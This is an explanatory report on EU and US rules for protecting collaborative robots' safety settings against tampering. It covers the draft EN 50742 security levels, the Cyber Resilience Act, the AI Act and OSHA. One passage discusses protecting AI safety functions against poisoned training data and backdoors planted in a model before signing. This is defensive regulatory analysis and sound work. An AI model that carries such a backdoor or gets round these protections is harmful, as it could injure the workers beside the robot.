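| None, because the function is completely isolated | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 2 | 1 |
| Significant | 3 | 2 |
| Critical | 3 | 3 |

In the earlier example, a cobot fastens gearbox covers beside a worker with a speed limit of 0.2 m/s, and a maintenance company connects to it over the internet. The integrator's list of assets would include the speed and force limits, the safety planes, the tool data and the safety controller's program. The connections would include the maintenance link, the factory network, the teach pendant and a USB port. If nobody needs the USB port, the integrator disables it.

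The attack potentials in the next table are assumptions for this example. The worst injury is a crushed hand with permanent damage.

| Safety function | How an attacker could interfere | Attack potential | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and force limits | Load altered settings over the internet | Significant | 3 |
| Restart interlock | Send a false signal over the factory network | Moderate | 2 |
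| Enabling switch | Open the pendant and alter the wiring | Low | 1 |
| Hard-wired emergency stop | No data connection to attack | None | 0 |

For the speed limit, the three higher levels would mean the following protections:

| Protection | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of users, programs and devices | Checked | Checked | Checked individually |
| Permission to change settings | Required | Required | Tied to specific privileges, such as a role |
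| Integrity of stored settings | Check at start-up, for example with a checksum | Check at start-up and periodically | Cryptographic check at start-up and periodically |
| Origin of new settings | No requirement | Check at installation, for example with a signature | Signature check at installation |
| Starting the software | Integrity check | Integrity check | Secure boot |
| Values entered | Must lie within defined boundaries | Stricter checks, including of format and meaning | Strictest checks, which also consider context |

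A forged configuration with a matching checksum, like IOActive's, could pass the integrity check at level 1. At level 2, a signature check would reject it at installation. Level 3 adds cryptographic checks while the robot is working. The draft accepts a plain hash for these checks, although a keyed code is harder to forge.

The boundaries on entered values may be the most useful protection against an authorised technician in a hurry. If the integrator sets the boundary at 0.23 m/s, the controller must reject 0.5 m/s even at level 1. However, the draft lets the designer choose the boundary, and no level requires a second person to approve a change.

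The level also depends heavily on the assessor's judgement. If the factory removed the internet connection, the assessor might lower the attack potential to moderate, which means level 2. If the assessor also decided that such a slow arm could only bruise someone, level 1 would be enough. That second decision could easily be wrong, because an intruder would raise the speed.

The draft requires each log entry to include only the type of intervention and a way to place it in sequence, such as a timestamp. The entry doesn't have to include the person's name or the old and new values. The log can use a checksum to identify a change to safety settings, so an intruder who forged a configuration with the same checksum might leave no visible trace. Failed attempts to change a setting don't have to be logged.

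Approach B is for manufacturers that already use IEC 62443. They follow its development process and apply a fixed list of its requirements, mostly at security level 2 of 4. The draft lets manufacturers choose either approach. An internet-connected cobot would need the highest level under Approach A but mostly the second-lowest under Approach B. The two scales measure different things, so Approach B is not necessarily less strict.

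### Whether the standard will be ready

In April 2026, the Commission's expert group heard that EN 50742 was planned for publication in October. On 5 October, IBF Solutions reported that national standards bodies had the final draft for the last vote, so the levels and protections described above may still change.

After the standard is published, the Commission also has to cite it in the EU's Official Journal to give it full legal effect. Authorities then presume that a machine built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Without that presumption, a manufacturer has to demonstrate adequate protection in some other way.

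If EN 50742 is late, some manufacturers may also have to pay a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state, to assess their products' protection against tampering. Part B of the regulation's Annex I includes devices that detect people and logic units for safety functions, so it covers many safety scanners and safety PLCs. Their makers can certify their own products only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. According to the European Commission's minutes, older certificates remain valid until they expire, and a supplementary certificate can cover just the new cybersecurity or AI requirements.

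Products in Part A always require a notified body. Part A includes safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. A learned detector such as the one in Agility's Digit 5 could qualify if it counts as self-evolving.

### The dispute over delay

Industry associations asked the Commission in January 2026 to postpone point 1.1.9 and the tracing log until 11 December 2027, when the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act begin. The *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) from CECIMO, which represents European machine tool makers, argued that the requirements were unclear, the standards would arrive too late and manufacturers would have to go through compliance twice.

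CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) lists compliance costs that add up to €1.33 million. About 90% of this would pay six full-time employees for two years to make repeated revisions. Some manufacturers expected duplicated requirements to cost them an additional €5 million. These are the industry's own estimates. The Cyber Resilience Act would require much of the work anyway, such as listing software components and securing updates.

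The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) strongly opposed the postponement. It also opposed a second request, to delay the independent assessment of AI systems until at least 24 months after the official guidance on them was ready. In April, the Commission replied that it foresaw no delay and was giving priority to the standards. A manufacturers' representative suggested preparing a "Plan B" in case the standards were late.

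The industry's complaint about timing is fair, because even publication on 1 October would have left less than four months before the rules applied. But robots sold during an eleven-month postponement could work beside people for 20 years without the new protections. Since the standards were late, it would have been better for authorities to accept the final draft as evidence of good practice for a short period than to suspend the requirement.

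### AI in safety functions

The EU's AI Act also covers some safety functions, such as a vision system that stops a robot when it detects a person. The Act treats such systems as high-risk, and its duties were originally due to apply alongside the Machinery Regulation from August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the relationship between the two laws when it entered into force on 27 July 2026.

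The regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A. Only a few of its provisions apply to those in Section B, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Until then, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that their AI meets the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements.

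Legislators said the move would prevent overlapping rules and conflicting interpretations. Hartmut Rauen of the German machinery association VDMA had called for an end to "burdensome double regulation", as plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy* reported. During the negotiations, however, VDMA warned that complicated additions could cancel out the benefit, and recommended keeping the original provisions if legislators could not agree on a real simplification.

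The ETUC's objection to delaying independent assessment is about a different proposal, but the concern is relevant here too, because workers will depend on rules that do not exist yet. EUROGIP says that the legislators aim to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, and that the result depends on what the Commission writes.

Article 15 of the AI Act is the most important passage to carry over for tamper resistance. It requires measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, corrupted pre-trained models and inputs designed to deceive a model. Point 1.1.9 of the Machinery Regulation protects critical software and data in general terms but does not mention training data. A manufacturer might therefore argue that a signed model is adequately protected, even if someone planted a backdoor in it before it was signed.

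These AI duties would not apply to many behaviour models. A planner that decides which object to pick up, for example, does not normally perform a safety function, although someone could be injured if it chose a knife. The integrator would still have to include that danger in the ordinary risk assessment.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software that can connect to another device or a network, including connected robots. Its main duties, which apply from 11 December 2027, require manufacturers to assess cybersecurity risks, deliver products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. A default password like the one on older MiR safety PLCs would very likely break these rules.

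Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, as Pilz's *Machinery Regulation will be Mandatory in Less Than a Year* (2026) notes. They must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The duty also covers products already on the market, such as a connected cobot sold in 2020. Manufacturers do not have to report every flaw that a researcher finds in a laboratory.

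The Act also requires programs and settings to be protected against changes the user has not authorised. If the factory is the user and its manager approves a dangerous speed, the change is authorised. The Machinery Regulation therefore remains the more important law for changes made to increase output.

Industrial robots often outlast the minimum support period. If a manufacturer provided updates for ten years and the robot worked for twenty, the factory would have to protect it without new patches for the last ten.

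### Who becomes the manufacturer

A company that substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties under the Machinery Regulation. The modification may be physical or digital, but it must meet three conditions:

- The original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It makes new guards or protective devices necessary in a way that requires changes to the existing safety control system, or it requires extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

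A factory that lowers a cobot's speed within the range in the manual does not become its manufacturer. It does become the manufacturer of the affected machinery if it raises the limit from 0.2 to 0.5 m/s, beyond the range the integrator planned, and the higher speed is safe only with a new scanner connected to the safety controller. The factory then has to assess that machinery, prepare the documents and declare that the machinery complies. These duties apply even if the factory leaves out the scanner, because they depend on what the change requires.

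Smaller changes may also be dangerous without being substantial. If a technician shortens a scanner zone and restoring the old value fixes the problem, the factory probably does not become a manufacturer. A separate EU directive still requires it, as an employer, to keep work equipment safe throughout its working life.

ABB's *What machine builders need to know about the EU Machinery Regulation* warns that adding remote access to an older machine may count as a substantial modification. A new connection meets that definition only if it makes one of the listed protective measures necessary, and a firewall would not normally count as a guard or protective device. A factory that adds remote access should assess the change carefully even if it does not become the manufacturer.

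The Cyber Resilience Act has a narrower rule for outsiders who modify a product. It treats them as the manufacturer only if they also make the modified product available on the market. A factory that changes a robot for its own use would normally not meet that condition, but a dealer who installs new control software and resells the robot might.

### The United States

American federal law has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation for industrial robots. Manufacturers need not declare before selling a robot that it resists tampering, though they may face claims for damages if a defective product injures someone. Workplace safety law applies to the employer. OSHA enforces it in many states, and the others run their own programmes, which must be at least as effective as OSHA's.

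OSHA has no standard specifically for robots. Its general rule on machine guarding requires employers to protect workers from dangers such as moving parts. Its lockout rule covers maintenance during which a machine could start unexpectedly, and many of the deaths in Layne's study happened in similar situations. For dangers that no specific standard covers, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

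ANSI/A3 R15.06, the American version of ISO 10218, is a voluntary standard, and OSHA has not written it into its rules. A customer may still require it in a purchase contract, and a court may consider it in a claim for damages. OSHA can also use it as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard and that a practical remedy exists.

Suppose a supervisor approves the higher speed of 0.5 m/s for the cobot beside the bench. OSHA can act before anyone is hurt, but it may struggle to prove a breach of the general duty. At that speed the arm would exceed the contact limit for a trapped person, but this does not prove that serious harm is likely, because the limit is meant to prevent even minor injuries. The guarding rule may be easier to apply, because OSHA would have to show that the arm exposes workers to a hazard, but not that death or serious harm is likely.

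If a technician secretly raised a robot's speed, OSHA would have to show that the employer knew of the danger or could have discovered it with reasonable care. The employer could reply that it had a clear rule against such changes, trained its staff, checked for violations and punished those it found. Regularly comparing the robot's settings with an approved copy would protect workers and support this defence. An employer that had tolerated bypassed safeguards for years would have much more difficulty using it.

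A change made by an intruder is the hardest case. The employer did not make it, and no OSHA standard requires protection against forged robot settings. OSHA could argue that the hazard is now recognised, because the 2025 edition of R15.06 includes cybersecurity. That argument would be stronger against a factory that had ignored a manufacturer's warning about a specific flaw than against one that was considered secure at the time but was breached by a new method.

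In 2025, the maximum federal fine was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. A large manufacturer might earn more than $16,550 by running a production line faster, so the risk of compensation claims or a fine for a wilful violation may deter it more.

American employers must report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. No federal rule requires robots to keep a record of changes to their safety settings. Investigators therefore depend on whatever the manufacturer chose to log, although a company that sells the same model in Europe may give its American robots the log that European law requires.
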